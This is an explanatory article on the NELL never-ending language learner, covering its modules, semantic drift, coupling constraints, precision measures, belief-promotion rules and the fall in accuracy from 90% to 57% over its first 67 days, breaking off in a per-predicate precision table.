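# NELL's record from 2010 to the end of its run: how accurate its beliefs stayed as it read the Web for years

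## What NELL was built to do, and how its accuracy can be measured

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, is a computer program that read Web pages around the clock, stored simple facts from them, and retrained itself on those facts. One such fact is that Pittsburgh is a city, and another is that people serve tea with biscuits. Tom Mitchell's research group at Carnegie Mellon University built NELL with Estevam Hruschka of the Federal University of São Carlos in Brazil, and set it running in January 2010 (on 12 January, according to a 2017 talk by Mitchell).

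Most machine-learning programs train on examples that people have labelled. NELL's designers gave it only about a dozen examples of each thing it was to learn, and after that it produced most of its training data itself. A program that learns from its own conclusions can also learn from its own mistakes, and the interesting question is how much NELL did so over the years. Other systems provide little evidence on this. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *Never-Ending Learning* (2015) that they could point to almost no working systems of this kind.

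### The two daily tasks

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, set NELL two daily tasks. The reading task was to extract more facts from the Web into a growing knowledge base. The learning task was to read better than the day before. The test of this was whether NELL could go back to the previous day's text and extract more facts from it, more accurately.

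NELL's designers gave it a starting ontology, a list of predicates to fill with instances, along with rules on how the predicates relate. A predicate is either a category, such as city, which takes single noun phrases, or a relation, such as athletePlaysSport, which takes pairs of them. The ontology of early 2010 had 123 categories and 55 relations, each with 10 to 15 correct examples, called "seeds". The designers also supplied five text patterns for each category and five false examples for each relation, mostly made by shuffling the arguments of the true ones. NELL read a collection of 500 million English Web pages (about two billion sentences), and one part of NELL could also query the live Web.

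The 2010 version had four modules that proposed facts:

- CPL (Coupled Pattern Learner) learns phrases in running text, such as "mayor of X", and extracts whatever fills the gap.
- CSEAL (Coupled SEAL, after an older program for expanding sets) searches the Web for pages that contain known instances and mines their lists and tables for more.
- CMC (Coupled Morphological Classifier) looks only at the form of a noun phrase: its words, capitals, endings and parts of speech.
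- RL (Rule Learner) finds rules that derive new relation instances from stored ones, for example that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball.

In each iteration, every module runs on the current knowledge base and proposes candidates, which are possible facts with a probability and a note of the evidence. Another component, the Knowledge Integrator, promotes the best-supported candidates to beliefs, and the modules then retrain on the enlarged set of beliefs. The first 66 iterations took 67 days, or about a day each, but later ones took longer. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018), an expanded version of the 2015 paper, reports 1,064 iterations by July 2017, an average of about two and a half days each.

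The loop is a simplified form of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating unknown labels and refitting a model to those estimates. In every round, the full method would have had to estimate the truth of every fact NELL could state. The October 2010 slides *Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues) put this at 20 million noun phrases and 10<sup>14</sup> pairs of them. NELL therefore worked only with the facts it had gathered so far, and those facts shaped what it looked for next.

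### Semantic drift, and the constraints against it

The same slides show how such a loop goes wrong. Suppose the seeds for city are Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino. The phrases "mayor of X" and "live in X" appear with these names, so the learner adopts them as patterns. They bring in San Francisco and Austin, but also "denial", because people write "live in denial". With "denial" on the list of cities, the learner adopts "traits such as X" as a city pattern too, and on the next round it brings in "anxiety" and "selfishness".

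This is semantic drift, in which the meaning of a learned category changes gradually as the learner trains on its own mistakes. Each step in the example is reasonable given the step before it. The pattern "traits such as X" does occur with a term accepted as a city, but that acceptance was a mistake, and nothing inside the loop marks it as one.

The denial example is a simplified illustration, but Carlson got the same effect from real Web text in a single round in his doctoral thesis, *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning* (2010). He started with fifteen countries. Of the phrases that occurred with at least two of them, he kept the five that occurred least often with anything else. All five concerned war or diplomacy, including "invasion of X" and "ambassador to X". The new "countries" he extracted with them included North Africa, Freetown and planet Earth.

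Carlson concluded that a dozen examples are too few to define a category. Four city names fit "place where people live" as well as they fit "city", and a program that learns only about cities cannot tell which is meant. His remedy was to learn many predicates at once, using rules called coupling constraints to exclude combinations that cannot be true together. The ontology might state that nothing is both a city and an emotion. If NELL already holds denial as an emotion, it cannot accept denial as a city, so it does not go on to learn "traits such as X" as a pattern for cities. CPL also uses the known emotions as counter-examples when it decides whether "live in X" is too general a pattern to keep.

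Mutual exclusion is one of five kinds of constraint that Mitchell and colleagues listed in 2015. NELL also used subset rules (every beverage is a food) and argument types (the relation zooInCity requires a zoo and a city). Modules that judged the same noun phrase from different evidence were supposed to agree. Each inference rule that NELL learned also became a constraint, because the relations it mentioned then had to be consistent with one another. In practice most of these constraints were soft, so NELL could violate one and incur a penalty.

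There is decent evidence that coupling helps in the short run. In slides from October 2010, Mitchell and colleagues report an experiment with 44 categories and 27 relations on 200 million pages. After ten iterations, 41% of the category instances from an uncoupled text learner were correct, compared with 59% for an uncoupled learner that used lists and tables and 90% for a coupled system that used both kinds of evidence. For relations, the gain over lists and tables alone was much smaller, from 91% to 95%. Ten iterations is also a short trial for a method meant to run forever.

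Coupling also has a limit that adding constraints does not remove, because a constraint catches a mistake only when the mistake contradicts one of NELL's existing beliefs. NELL can classify "planet Earth" as a country if it has not already put it in a category that excludes countries. If NELL first classifies "denial" as a city, the rule that a city cannot be an emotion keeps "denial" out of the emotions, where it belongs. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a learner on its own can at best detect that it is consistent, not that it is correct. People therefore had to check NELL's facts by hand to find out whether they were correct.

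### What counts as a belief

A percentage of correct beliefs is meaningful only if the reader knows which facts were counted, and NELL's designers changed what they called a belief. In 2010, Carlson and colleagues used the word for candidates that the Knowledge Integrator had promoted, of which there were 242,453 after 67 days. The 2015 and 2018 papers also count candidates as beliefs, at any level of confidence. By that definition NELL had 89 million beliefs in November 2014, 2 million of them held with high confidence, and 117 million in July 2017, 3.81 million of them held with high confidence.

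NELL's high-confidence beliefs, the closer match to the 242,453 promoted beliefs of 2010, grew to about 16 times that number. The later total of 117 million is about 480 times the 2010 figure, but it includes tens of millions of candidates that the later papers also call beliefs. The precision that judges measured on promoted beliefs in 2010 does not apply to these candidates.

### Measuring accuracy

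Precision is the share of a set of beliefs that human judges find correct. If they accept 800 out of 1,000, precision is 80%. Precision doesn't account for missing facts, so a knowledge base with only one belief has 100% precision if that belief is true. Judges can't check hundreds of thousands of beliefs, so they check a random sample. At the 95% confidence level, the resulting estimate can be off by up to about ten percentage points with a sample of 100 beliefs, and by nearly twenty with a sample of 25.

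Precision also depends on whether all beliefs are pooled or each predicate is scored separately and the scores averaged. Suppose a knowledge base has 900 beliefs about card games, half of them correct, and 100 about rivers, all correct. Pooled, 550 of the 1,000 beliefs are correct, a precision of 55%. Averaged over the two predicates, precision is 75%. The pooled figure is the chance that a belief drawn at random is correct, while the average describes how NELL does on a typical predicate, however few beliefs that predicate holds.

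Another way to test the program is to have it rank its predictions for a predicate, most confident first, and then judge the list. Here is an invented list of ten predictions for the category "city".

| Rank | Prediction | Correct? | Share correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chicago | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | Lima | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 3 | Europe | no | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | Oslo | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 |
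| 5 | Nairobi | yes | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 6 | California | no | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 7 | denial | no | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| 8 | Osaka | yes | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| 9 | anxiety | no | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| 10 | Turin | yes | 6/10 = 0.60 |

Six of the ten predictions are correct, so the set has a precision of 60%. Precision at 10 is the share of correct items among the ten predictions the system is most confident of, so here it is also 60%. The two measures can differ when the list is longer. If the list had 1,000 items and every item after the tenth were wrong, precision at 10 would still be 60%, but the precision of the whole list would be 0.6%. Precision at 10 also has a ceiling for small categories. A category with only seven members, for example, cannot score above 70% if each member appears once.

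Average precision takes the order into account. To calculate it, one usually goes down the list, records the share correct so far at each correct item, and averages those shares. For the list above, that is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.625 + 0.60) / 6, or about 0.80. Average precision would drop to 0.44 if the four errors were at the top of the list and rise to 1.0 if they were at the bottom, while precision at 10 would stay at 0.6. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over several predicates, so adding a second predicate that scored 0.40 would give 0.60. Such a score is easy to misread as the percentage of correct facts, but the list in the table scores 0.80 with four errors in ten items.

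The later papers used such ranked lists, up to 1,000 predictions long, and called the predictions "novel". In 2015, Mitchell and colleagues used the word to mean that no human had given NELL any input on the item, so a "novel" fact could already be in the knowledge base.

A score for the top of a ranked list and the precision of all stored beliefs can move in opposite directions. Suppose NELL has promoted 1,000 cities, of which 900 are correct, and its ten most confident predictions are those in the table, with a precision at 10 of 0.6. A year later it has promoted 1,000 more, but only 500 of these are correct, because the well-known cities ran out early and the later ones were harder. The precision of the stored beliefs has fallen from 90% to 70% (1,400 correct out of 2,000). Meanwhile, the extra examples have sharpened the best patterns, and nine of the ten most confident predictions are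 now correct, which raises precision at 10 to 0.9.

These results are consistent because the knowledge base keeps the doubtful cases that NELL accepted along the way, while the ten most confident predictions leave out nearly all of them. Improvement in the ranked predictions from the same text is evidence that NELL learned to read better, but the 70% figure is the relevant one for anyone who wants to use the stored facts.

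## How a candidate fact became a belief

The precision of NELL's beliefs depended heavily on which candidate facts the Knowledge Integrator accepted. In the first version, the Integrator followed a few fixed rules, a strategy that Carlson and colleagues called "hard-coded" and "intuitive". NELL could not learn to improve this strategy, though it could learn new patterns for cities and new rules about athletes.

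### The rule of 2010

For the Knowledge Integrator to promote a candidate, all of the following had to hold:

- Either one module gave the candidate a probability above 0.9, or several modules proposed it with lower probabilities.
- If the candidate put a phrase in a category, the phrase did not already belong to a category that excludes the new one.
- If the candidate was a relation, both arguments were at least candidates for the right categories, and NELL did not already hold either of them as a member of an excluded category.
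- The predicate had not yet gained 250 new beliefs in that iteration.

The cap of 250 rarely came into play. With 178 predicates it allowed 44,500 promotions per iteration, and NELL averaged about 3,700.

The check on arguments was loose. One of the sample beliefs in the 2010 paper is that Dublin Airport is a city in Ireland. To pass the check, "Dublin Airport" only had to be a candidate city. A single text pattern was enough to make it one, as long as NELL had not already accepted it as something that cannot be a city.

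NELL never demoted a candidate once it had promoted it, so every later exclusion check ran against a list that still contained all the old mistakes. *Learning to Refine an Automatically Extracted Knowledge Base using Markov Logic* (Jiang, Lowd and Dou, 2012) pointed out that a false belief could therefore keep out later, correct facts that contradicted it, even when the evidence for them was overwhelming.

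### Where the probabilities came from

CPL, the module that read running text, calculated a candidate's probability as 1 − 0.5<sup>c</sup>, where c is the number of accepted CPL patterns that extracted the candidate. CSEAL, which read lists and tables, used the same formula, with c as the number of page templates that extracted the candidate.

| Matching patterns (c) | Probability | Enough without a second module? |
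|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 0.75 | no |
| 3 | 0.875 | no |
| 4 | 0.9375 | yes |

Carlson and colleagues described the formula as a heuristic, and a score of 0.9375 does not mean that judges found 94% of such candidates correct. The formula can be read as assuming that each pattern is wrong half the time, independently of the others, so the chance that all four are wrong is one in sixteen. It counts every pattern equally, so "live in X" is as good as "mayor of X" as evidence that X is a city.

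Patterns also overlap. By iteration 100 NELL had learned 490 patterns for emotions, according to the October 2010 slides by Mitchell and colleagues. Among the earliest were "heart full of X", "heart is full of X", "heart was full of X" and "hearts full of X". By the formula, a phrase that occurs with all four scores 0.9375, although the four are grammatical forms of one piece of evidence. A phrase that doesn't belong in a category can also match four patterns more easily as the category collects more of them.

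The Rule Learner (RL) estimated its probabilities from facts already in the knowledge base, which could also mislead. The same slides list a rule that any team that plays basketball plays in the NBA. It had a probability of 0.94, with 35 supporting cases and no counter-examples, probably because NELL had not yet stored the leagues of other basketball teams. Human reviewers rejected this rule. In the first 67 days, people checked RL's rules every ten iterations and approved 92% of them, but nobody checked the text patterns or page templates.

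CMC was a conventional statistical classifier that categorized phrases by their form. The designers let it start on a category only after NELL had promoted 100 instances for it to train on. It assessed only candidates that other modules had proposed, and in practice it mostly provided a second source of evidence for them. It needed a probability of at least 0.75 to accept a candidate and could accept at most 30 per category in each iteration.

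Carlson and colleagues gave no minimum probability for candidates with several sources, so a second source made promotion much easier. As they stated the rule, a phrase that matched two text patterns (0.75) remained a candidate, while a phrase that matched one text pattern and one page template (0.5 each) became a belief. The second phrase would also score 0.75 if the formula were applied across both modules, so it was promoted because it had two different kinds of evidence.

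### Why agreement counted, and when it should not have

The argument for trusting agreement is that modules that use different evidence should seldom make the same mistake. Suppose two modules each wrongly accept 20% of the phrases that are not cities. If their errors are independent, both accept only 4% of those phrases (0.2 × 0.2). If they always err on the same phrases, the figure stays at 20%, so requiring the second module to agree removes no errors.

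Whether the modules' errors are independent makes a large difference to precision. Suppose 200 of 1,000 phrases are cities, and two modules each accept all 200 plus 160 other phrases. Either module alone has a precision of 56%. If their errors are independent, both modules accept the 200 cities and only 32 other phrases, so requiring agreement raises precision to 86%. If they make exactly the same errors, precision stays at 56%.

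The October 2010 slides cite theory behind this approach, going back to work by Avrim Blum and Mitchell in 1998, on learning one category from two separate views of the data. If the views are independent given the true label, a program can start from a weak classifier and learn the category from unlabelled data. How often the classifiers for the two views disagree also sets an upper limit on how often each can be wrong.

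Carlson and colleagues reported how many of the first 242,453 promotions had such agreement behind them:

| Evidence for the promotion | Beliefs |
|---|---|
| CSEAL alone | 51,987 |
| CPL alone | 48,786 |
| RL alone | 1,914 |
| CMC alone | 423 |
| More than one module | 139,342 |

The four single-module counts add up to 103,110, or about 43% of the total. (All the counts in the table add up to one less than the published total.) By the formula, each of the roughly 100,000 beliefs that rested on CPL or CSEAL alone was supported by at least four of that module's patterns or templates.

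Carlson and colleagues took the 57% of beliefs with several sources as general support for their principle of using modules with mostly independent errors. This is weak evidence, because two modules that make the same mistakes will often agree, just as two accurate ones will. Comparing the precision of single-source and multi-source beliefs would be a better test, but the 2010 paper reports precision only by period and by predicate.

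The modules could also make the same errors because they all retrained on the same beliefs. Although they looked at different evidence, one false or ambiguous belief could mislead several of them at once. Carlson and colleagues found one such case, in which CPL and CMC both accepted "persistent cookies" as a baked good. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that NELL came close to making its modules' errors independent but did not in general succeed.

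### Deletion and other changes after 2010

People were the first to remove beliefs. From iteration 100, in mid-2010, reviewers could delete everything added to a predicate after an iteration they chose.

It is harder to establish when NELL began to delete beliefs by itself. According to the 2010 paper, it did not yet do so. In the 2015 paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe modules that propose deletions as well as additions, and they include the removal of old incorrect beliefs in NELL's daily task. The 2018 version adds that NELL can delete beliefs it has lost confidence in. Neither paper dates the change. Jiang and colleagues worked with data from iteration 165, which NELL reached in late 2010, and they mention only people removing incorrect facts. NELL therefore probably began deleting beliefs by itself between late 2010 and the end of 2014, though the lack of any mention in Jiang and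 colleagues' work is only weak evidence against an earlier date.

NELL could recover from a mistake by deleting it, but only if the mistake lost its support. A false belief helps train the patterns that support it, as "denial" did with "traits such as X". Some repairs also remained manual. *NELL2RDF* (Giménez-García, Duarte and colleagues, 2018) lists the components that left traces in NELL's data. One, KbManipulation, was meant to correct old bugs in how NELL indexed its knowledge. NELL should have removed several of these bugs automatically but had no process for doing so.

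The exclusion check became less strict. In early 2010 NELL stored facts about strings of text, so if it had accepted "apple" as a fruit, it could not also accept "apple" as a company. Later that year the designers separated words from the things they name in the knowledge base, so a phrase could belong to several categories if the evidence for each was strong. By 2018 most of the coupling constraints were also soft, so a conflict with an existing belief no longer necessarily blocked a candidate.

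NELL still checked each constraint only locally, so within one iteration a change to one belief could affect only the beliefs that a constraint linked to it directly. If NELL became less confident that a phrase named a city, it could reconsider a zooInCity belief about that phrase, but anything that depended on the zooInCity belief had to wait for the next iteration. At the average pace of two and a half days per iteration, a correction would take about a week to travel three links. Meanwhile, the modules kept training on the beliefs that the correction had not yet reached.

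The original test of evidence barely changed. In both the 2015 and the 2018 papers, a belief is high-confidence if a single module gives it a score of at least 0.9 or multiple modules propose it independently. The original threshold was "above 0.9", but the change makes no difference to the pattern formula, which never produces exactly 0.9. Giménez-García and colleagues give only the 0.9 threshold for promotion. They may mean the final score that the Knowledge Integrator assigned after combining the modules' proposals.

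At some point after 2013, the designers split CPL into one part for categories and another for relations. NELL then promoted what the category part had learned only if the relation part agreed.

The rule of "several sources" stayed the same while the number of modules grew, which could have made it easier for a false candidate to pass by accident. Three modules judged categories in early 2010, and by 2018 each category had five or six. If we again assume that every module wrongly accepts 20% of non-cities, independently of the others, the chance that at least two accept a given non-city is about 10% with three modules and about 34% with six. Whether false candidates passed more easily in practice depends on how the later Knowledge Integrator weighed weak proposals, which the papers describe only in outline.

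### The joint-inference upgrade

The Knowledge Integrator mostly evaluated candidates one at a time against NELL's existing beliefs. An alternative is joint inference, which searches for the set of facts that best fits all the evidence and constraints at once, so the order in which facts arrive does not affect the result.

Jiang and colleagues applied a method called Markov logic to NELL's data from iteration 165. They treated the ontology's constraints as unbreakable and NELL's confidence scores as evidence to weigh. To test the method, they labelled 4,511 randomly sampled facts from 13 relations and 10 categories, mostly about sports. They counted a fact as accepted by NELL if NELL had promoted it.

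| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL's own promotions | 0.801 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.765 |
| Joint inference without human labels | 0.694 | 0.751 | 0.721 | 0.840 |
| Joint inference with human labels | 0.836 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.899 |

Recall is the share of the correct facts in the sample that a method accepts. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a method ranks correct facts above wrong ones across all cut-offs for accepting a fact.

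NELL's rule was fairly precise on this sample, but it left out 42% of the correct facts. Joint inference with human labels did better on every measure, but it needed 9,887 labelled training examples. The version without labels found more of the correct facts than NELL, but 31% of what it accepted was wrong, compared with 20% for NELL. For a program that trains on whatever it accepts, the extra errors could outweigh the extra correct facts. A stricter cut-off might have fixed this, since the method ranked facts better overall.

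*Knowledge Graph Identification*, published in 2013 by Pujara, Miao and colleagues, including William Cohen of the NELL team, presented a faster method. Its main example is Kyrgyzstan, which NELL's modules had proposed both as a country and as a bird, and under six spellings. NELL was also highly confident that Bishkek was the capital of the "Kyrgyz Republic", and only a country can have a capital. A program that recognises "Kyrgyzstan" and "Kyrgyz Republic" as the same place can therefore reject the claim that Kyrgyzstan is a bird.

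The method gives each possible fact a truth value between 0 and 1. Each rule has a weight w and a distance d, which measures how far the current truth values are from satisfying the rule. In the simplest form, the program then looks for the truth values that minimize the sum of w × d over all rules. For two categories that exclude each other, with truth values a and b, the distance is a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative.

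As an example with invented numbers, suppose the modules propose "country" for Kyrgyzstan at 0.9 and "bird" at 0.7, and the fact about the capital also supports "country" at 0.9. The exclusion rule has a weight of 2, and each piece of evidence has a weight of 1.

- If both truth values stay where they are, the exclusion rule has a distance of 0.6, which costs 1.2.
- If "bird" drops to 0.1, there is no conflict, but the value is now 0.6 below the evidence for "bird", which costs 0.6.
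- If "country" drops to 0.3, there is no conflict either, but the value is 0.6 below two pieces of evidence, which costs 1.2.

The solution with the lowest penalty drops the bird category. Without the fact about the capital, lowering either value would add a penalty of 0.6, so the method would not favor the country category. NELL's 2010 rule would have kept whichever category it had promoted first.

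Because truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the search becomes a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. In Markov logic, every fact must be either true or false, and Jiang and colleagues could only make it work at NELL's scale by ignoring most of the facts more than two links away from the ones they were judging.

On a NELL dataset with over a million extractions, Pujara and colleagues reported that their method had a better F1 and area under the curve than existing methods and ran much faster. *Using Semantics and Statistics to Turn Data into Knowledge* (Pujara, Miao and colleagues, 2015) says it was about ten times faster. *Large-Scale Knowledge Graph Identification using PSL* (Pujara, Miao and colleagues, 2013), a workshop paper, reports the method's accuracy on NELL's candidates from iteration 194, in January 2011. When facts were ranked by truth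 value, 96% of the top 1% were correct, as were 90% of the top 10% and 74% of the top 25%. Those percentages are for the new method alone, so the clearest published comparison with NELL's own rule is still the table from Jiang and colleagues.

Both experiments cleaned up a snapshot of NELL's data and used NELL's own promotions as one source of evidence in their models. Neither had NELL retrain on the cleaned beliefs for hundreds of iterations, so they do not show how much semantic drift the better method would have prevented.

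In 2015, NELL's designers wrote that they were upgrading the Knowledge Integrator to the method of Pujara and colleagues. In 2018, they wrote that such an upgrade would be helpful in the future, so NELL seems to have run without it for at least its first seven and a half years.

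## The first 67 days: precision of new beliefs falls from 90% to 57%

The first long trial of the 2010 promotion rule lasted 67 days. Carlson and colleagues wanted to know whether NELL could stay precise over dozens of iterations while filling 123 categories and 55 relations. Carlson's thesis experiments on coupling had run for only ten iterations. In this trial, NELL completed 66 iterations and promoted 242,453 beliefs.

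About 95% of these beliefs assigned a noun phrase to a category, such as *Thrasher* to magazines. Only 5%, or roughly 12,000, were relation instances, such as the belief that Will Smith starred in *Seven Pounds*. Overall precision therefore mostly reflects how well NELL learned categories.

NELL promoted almost 10,000 beliefs in the first iteration and a few thousand in each later one. It promoted relations in bursts, mainly because RL, the module that learned inference rules, ran only after every tenth iteration. Some predicates stopped gaining beliefs early, but most were still growing at the end. Carlson and colleagues took this steady growth as a sign that NELL could learn much more if it kept running.

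### How the judges checked the beliefs

Carlson and colleagues divided the run into three periods of 22 iterations and randomly sampled 100 of the beliefs NELL promoted in each. Several people judged the samples and discussed any disagreements in detail. According to Carlson's thesis on the same experiment, another judge then made the final decision.

NELL did not record when a fact was true, so the judges accepted facts that had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach. They also allowed superfluous adjectives, as in "today's Chicago Tribune", though these were rare. Otherwise they were fairly strict, rejecting "Klingon Language" as an ethnic group and "Proceedings" as a publication. They also rejected the belief that Southwest has offices in San Diego, because the airline had no official corporate office there.

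The judges debated only a few items. They rejected "right posterior" as a body part but accepted "green leafy salad" as a vegetable. In a sample of 100, changing one decision moves the result by one percentage point. Carlson and colleagues don't report whether the judges knew which period a belief came from. That knowledge could have influenced close calls, but there were too few of these to explain a large decline.

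### The decline, and how certain it is

Here are the results, with the margin of error at the 95% confidence level and the numbers of true and false beliefs that the percentages imply:

| Iterations | New beliefs | Precision | Margin (points) | True beliefs (estimate) | False beliefs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | ±6 | 79,700 | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | ±9 | 55,300 | 22,600 |
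| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | ±10 | 43,400 | 32,700 |
| All 66 | 242,453 | 74% | ±5 | 178,300 | 64,200 |

The overall figure is an average of the three precisions, weighted by the number of beliefs in each period:

(0.90 × 88,502 + 0.71 × 77,835 + 0.57 × 76,116) / 242,453 ≈ 0.735

Carlson and colleagues rounded this to 74%. NELL never demoted a belief in this run, so 74% is also the precision of the whole knowledge base at the end. The same calculation gives about 81% after 44 iterations. In the last 22 iterations, little more than half of the beliefs NELL added were correct, but the overall figure fell more slowly because it still included the more accurate early beliefs.

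NELL promoted only 14% fewer beliefs in the last period than in the first, but the estimated number of true ones fell by 46%, and the number of false ones nearly quadrupled.

The margin of error for a precision p from a sample of n beliefs is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the last period, that is 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/100), or 9.7 percentage points. The true number of false beliefs, estimated at 32,700, could therefore be from about 25,000 to 40,000. For the first period, the range is about 3,600 to 14,000, so even at the extremes NELL added more false beliefs in the last period than in the first.

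Precision fell 33 points from 90% to 57%, with a margin of error of about 11 points when the sampling errors of both periods are combined, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 19-point fall from 90% to 71% also exceeds its margin of 11 points. The last drop, from 71% to 57%, is much less certain because it is 14 points with a margin of 13.

The 71% in the table covers only the beliefs from iterations 23 to 44. It is a different measurement from the 71% that NELL's designers later gave for the first six months.

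Carlson and colleagues called the results promising and described the decline in precision as slow, which is a generous description of a fall of 33 percentage points in little more than two months. They had some reason to be pleased with the early part of the run. In Carlson's earlier experiments, a program that promoted only facts that both the text learner and the list learner had found collected 9,463 facts at 92% precision. In its first 22 iterations, NELL collected more than nine times as many at about the same precision, though the comparison somewhat favours NELL because it had roughly twice as many predicates to fill, more text to read and more iterations.

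### How far NELL ran unattended

During the run, the only reported human intervention was approving or rejecting the inference rules that RL proposed. Carlson writes that a person did this six times, spending a few minutes each time.

RL learned an average of 66.5 new rules "per iteration", and the reviewer approved 92% of them. "Per iteration" presumably means per run of RL, because 66.5 rules in each of the 66 iterations would make almost 4,400, too many to check in a few minutes. Six runs would make 399 rules, about 367 of them approved. Only 12% of the approved rules, or about 44, implied any candidate that no other rule had already implied, but those 44 implied an average of 69.5 such candidates each.

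The reviewer rejected one rule that put a newspaper in New York if it was a blog and a company in the media sector. In iteration 40, RL learned a worse rule, that every team that plays football plays in the NFL, the American professional league. NELL then promoted "Aggies", a college team, and "Brazil", which has a national soccer team, as NFL teams. NELL could use only rules that the reviewer had approved, so this one must have passed, although reviewers rejected the equivalent rule about basketball teams and the NBA.

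The reviews of RL's rules can have had little direct effect on the 74% precision, because RL was the sole source of 1,914 beliefs, less than 1% of the total. Rejecting a bad rule could also prevent later errors that built on it, but most beliefs came from text patterns and page templates that no one checked. The run was therefore close to a test of NELL without human help.

### Was this the start of the continuous run?

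Carlson and colleagues give no dates for the 67 days. In *Never Ending Language Learning*, Mitchell (2014) dates the start of the continuous run to 12 January 2010, so the run would have reached day 67 on about 20 March.

The publication schedule makes this tight but possible. AAAI, whose conference published the paper, set deadlines of 21 January for submissions and 13 April for final versions. If the 67 days began on 12 January, the results can only have gone into the final version. If the January submission already included them, NELL must have started by mid-November 2009, in a separate, earlier run.

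Several details suggest a single run. In their October 2010 slides, Mitchell and colleagues chart the knowledge base's growth from January and mark precisions of 90%, 75%, 71% and 87%. The 90% matches the first period of the experiment, and the 75% is close to the overall result. The iteration counts also fit, since NELL would have completed 66 iterations by 20 March, and it had completed 100 by the time Carlson wrote up his thesis in May and 160 by 18 October. History of Information, a website on the history of media and computing, also describes NELL as running continuously since January 2010.

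An inconsistency in the thesis may be another clue. Carlson writes that the program ran for six days when he introduces the experiment, but gives 67 days in his results and conclusion. "Six days" could be left over from a draft written on about 18 January, just before the submission deadline, though that is speculative. On balance, the 67 days were very probably the start of the continuous run.

If so, RL's rules got worse too. After 120 iterations, the slides list 565 learned rules, of which 486 had passed review. Subtracting the estimated 399 proposals and 367 approvals from the first 67 days leaves 166 later proposals and 119 later approvals, so the approval rate fell from 92% to about 72%. This is a rough estimate because the two sources may have counted rules differently.

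### Why precision fell

Carlson and colleagues gave two reasons for the decline. One was that NELL found the easiest facts first, so later iterations needed more accurate modules to maintain the same precision. A famous city appears in many sentences and lists, while a village may appear in only a few. The other was that NELL made mistakes that led it to learn to make more.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the remaining facts were harder, NELL needed a higher standard of evidence or better modules. If it was training on its own mistaken beliefs, correcting errors early could have prevented many later ones.

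The three precision figures can't show how much each cause contributed. A program whose precision stayed at 95% on easy candidates and 50% on hard ones would have overall precision of 90%, 71% and 57%, as in the experiment, if easy candidates made up 89% of its promotions in the first period, 47% in the second and 16% in the third. But a program whose patterns deteriorate as it trains on false beliefs could produce the same figures with equally easy facts in every period. Precision also varied widely between predicates, so the pooled figure could fall just because more of the promotions went to those with low precision.

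The shape of the decline also doesn't settle whether mistakes led to more mistakes. If each one led to several more, the error rate might rise faster and faster. It rose by 19 points and then by 14, which looks more like a slowdown, but the margin of error on the difference between those two increases is about 21 points, so the decline could have been speeding up or slowing down.

Carlson's notes on individual errors are more useful, because they show how one mistake led to others. In iteration 6, NELL accepted "nut recipes" and "fruit recipes" as fruits. CMC, the module that classified phrases by their form, then learned that names of fruits end in "recipes", and NELL went on to promote "strawberry recipes" and "avocado recipes". In iteration 10, NELL promoted the string "3-2" as an award or tournament, which led it to promote similar strings, such as "7-1" and "6-5". Both series of errors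 began during NELL's most accurate period.

Other errors had little to do with either explanation. In the first iteration, when NELL had only its seeds to learn from, CSEAL extracted with high confidence "bivalves are filter feeders" as an invertebrate. In iteration 58, the same module returned the names of actors mixed with fragments of Web-page code. NELL promoted many of them, but the category stayed on track afterwards. A batch of errors like this would lower the precision of the last period even if it led to no others.

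Some evidence suggests that errors were concentrated in categories that had diverged from their intended meaning. After 100 iterations, a collaborator of Carlson's reviewed the promoted beliefs and could either mark single errors or discard everything a predicate had gained after a chosen point. The collaborator marked 5,762 category beliefs as errors and discarded another 76,146, or 93% of the category beliefs removed, because their categories had diverged. If NELL had merely been reaching harder facts in every category, the errors would probably have been more evenly spread.

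This is only moderate evidence that mistakes led to more mistakes. Discarding everything after a certain point also removes correct beliefs, so the 76,146 is not a count of errors. A category can also go wrong because NELL has already found most of its true members. Carlson describes knowing when to stop as one of the biggest challenges for programs that learn in this way. Once such a program has found nearly all the countries, many of the remaining candidates are not countries, and any it wrongly accepts become training examples. The shortage of easy facts would then start the cycle of mistakes.

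The judges found 82 errors in the 300 beliefs they checked. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how many of those errors came from text patterns that NELL had learned from false beliefs. Someone could have checked, because NELL kept a record of the evidence for each belief, and Carlson and colleagues put the judged samples and the learned patterns online.

A more direct test would be to remove the false beliefs after iteration 44, retrain the modules and run the last 22 iterations again. If precision stayed near 57%, the main problem would be that the remaining facts were harder. If it rose substantially, much of the decline would have come from NELL's earlier mistakes.

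## Baked goods, card games and sports positions: categories that went wrong

Only 57% of NELL's new beliefs in the last third of the 67-day run were correct. Most of the predicates that judges examined separately were still more than 90% accurate, but a few were mostly or entirely wrong. The published failures have at least five causes: ambiguous words, polluted sources, loosely defined relation arguments, missing rival categories, and categories with almost no members left to find.

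### Fourteen predicates across the run

To measure precision for individual predicates, Carlson and colleagues picked seven categories and seven relations at random from those with at least ten promoted beliefs. They judged 25 beliefs per predicate from each third of the run. Here are the results, with the number of beliefs that NELL promoted in brackets:

| Predicate | Iterations 1–22 | Iterations 23–44 | Iterations 45–66 |
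|---|---|---|---|
| cardGame | 40% (584) | 20% (552) | 0% (2,472) |
| city | 92% (4,311) | 80% (3,362) | 96% (1,002) |
| magazine | 96% (1,235) | 68% (788) | 80% (664) |
| recordLabel | 100% (1,384) | 100% (890) | 100% (748) |
| restaurant | 96% (242) | 88% (568) | 92% (523) |
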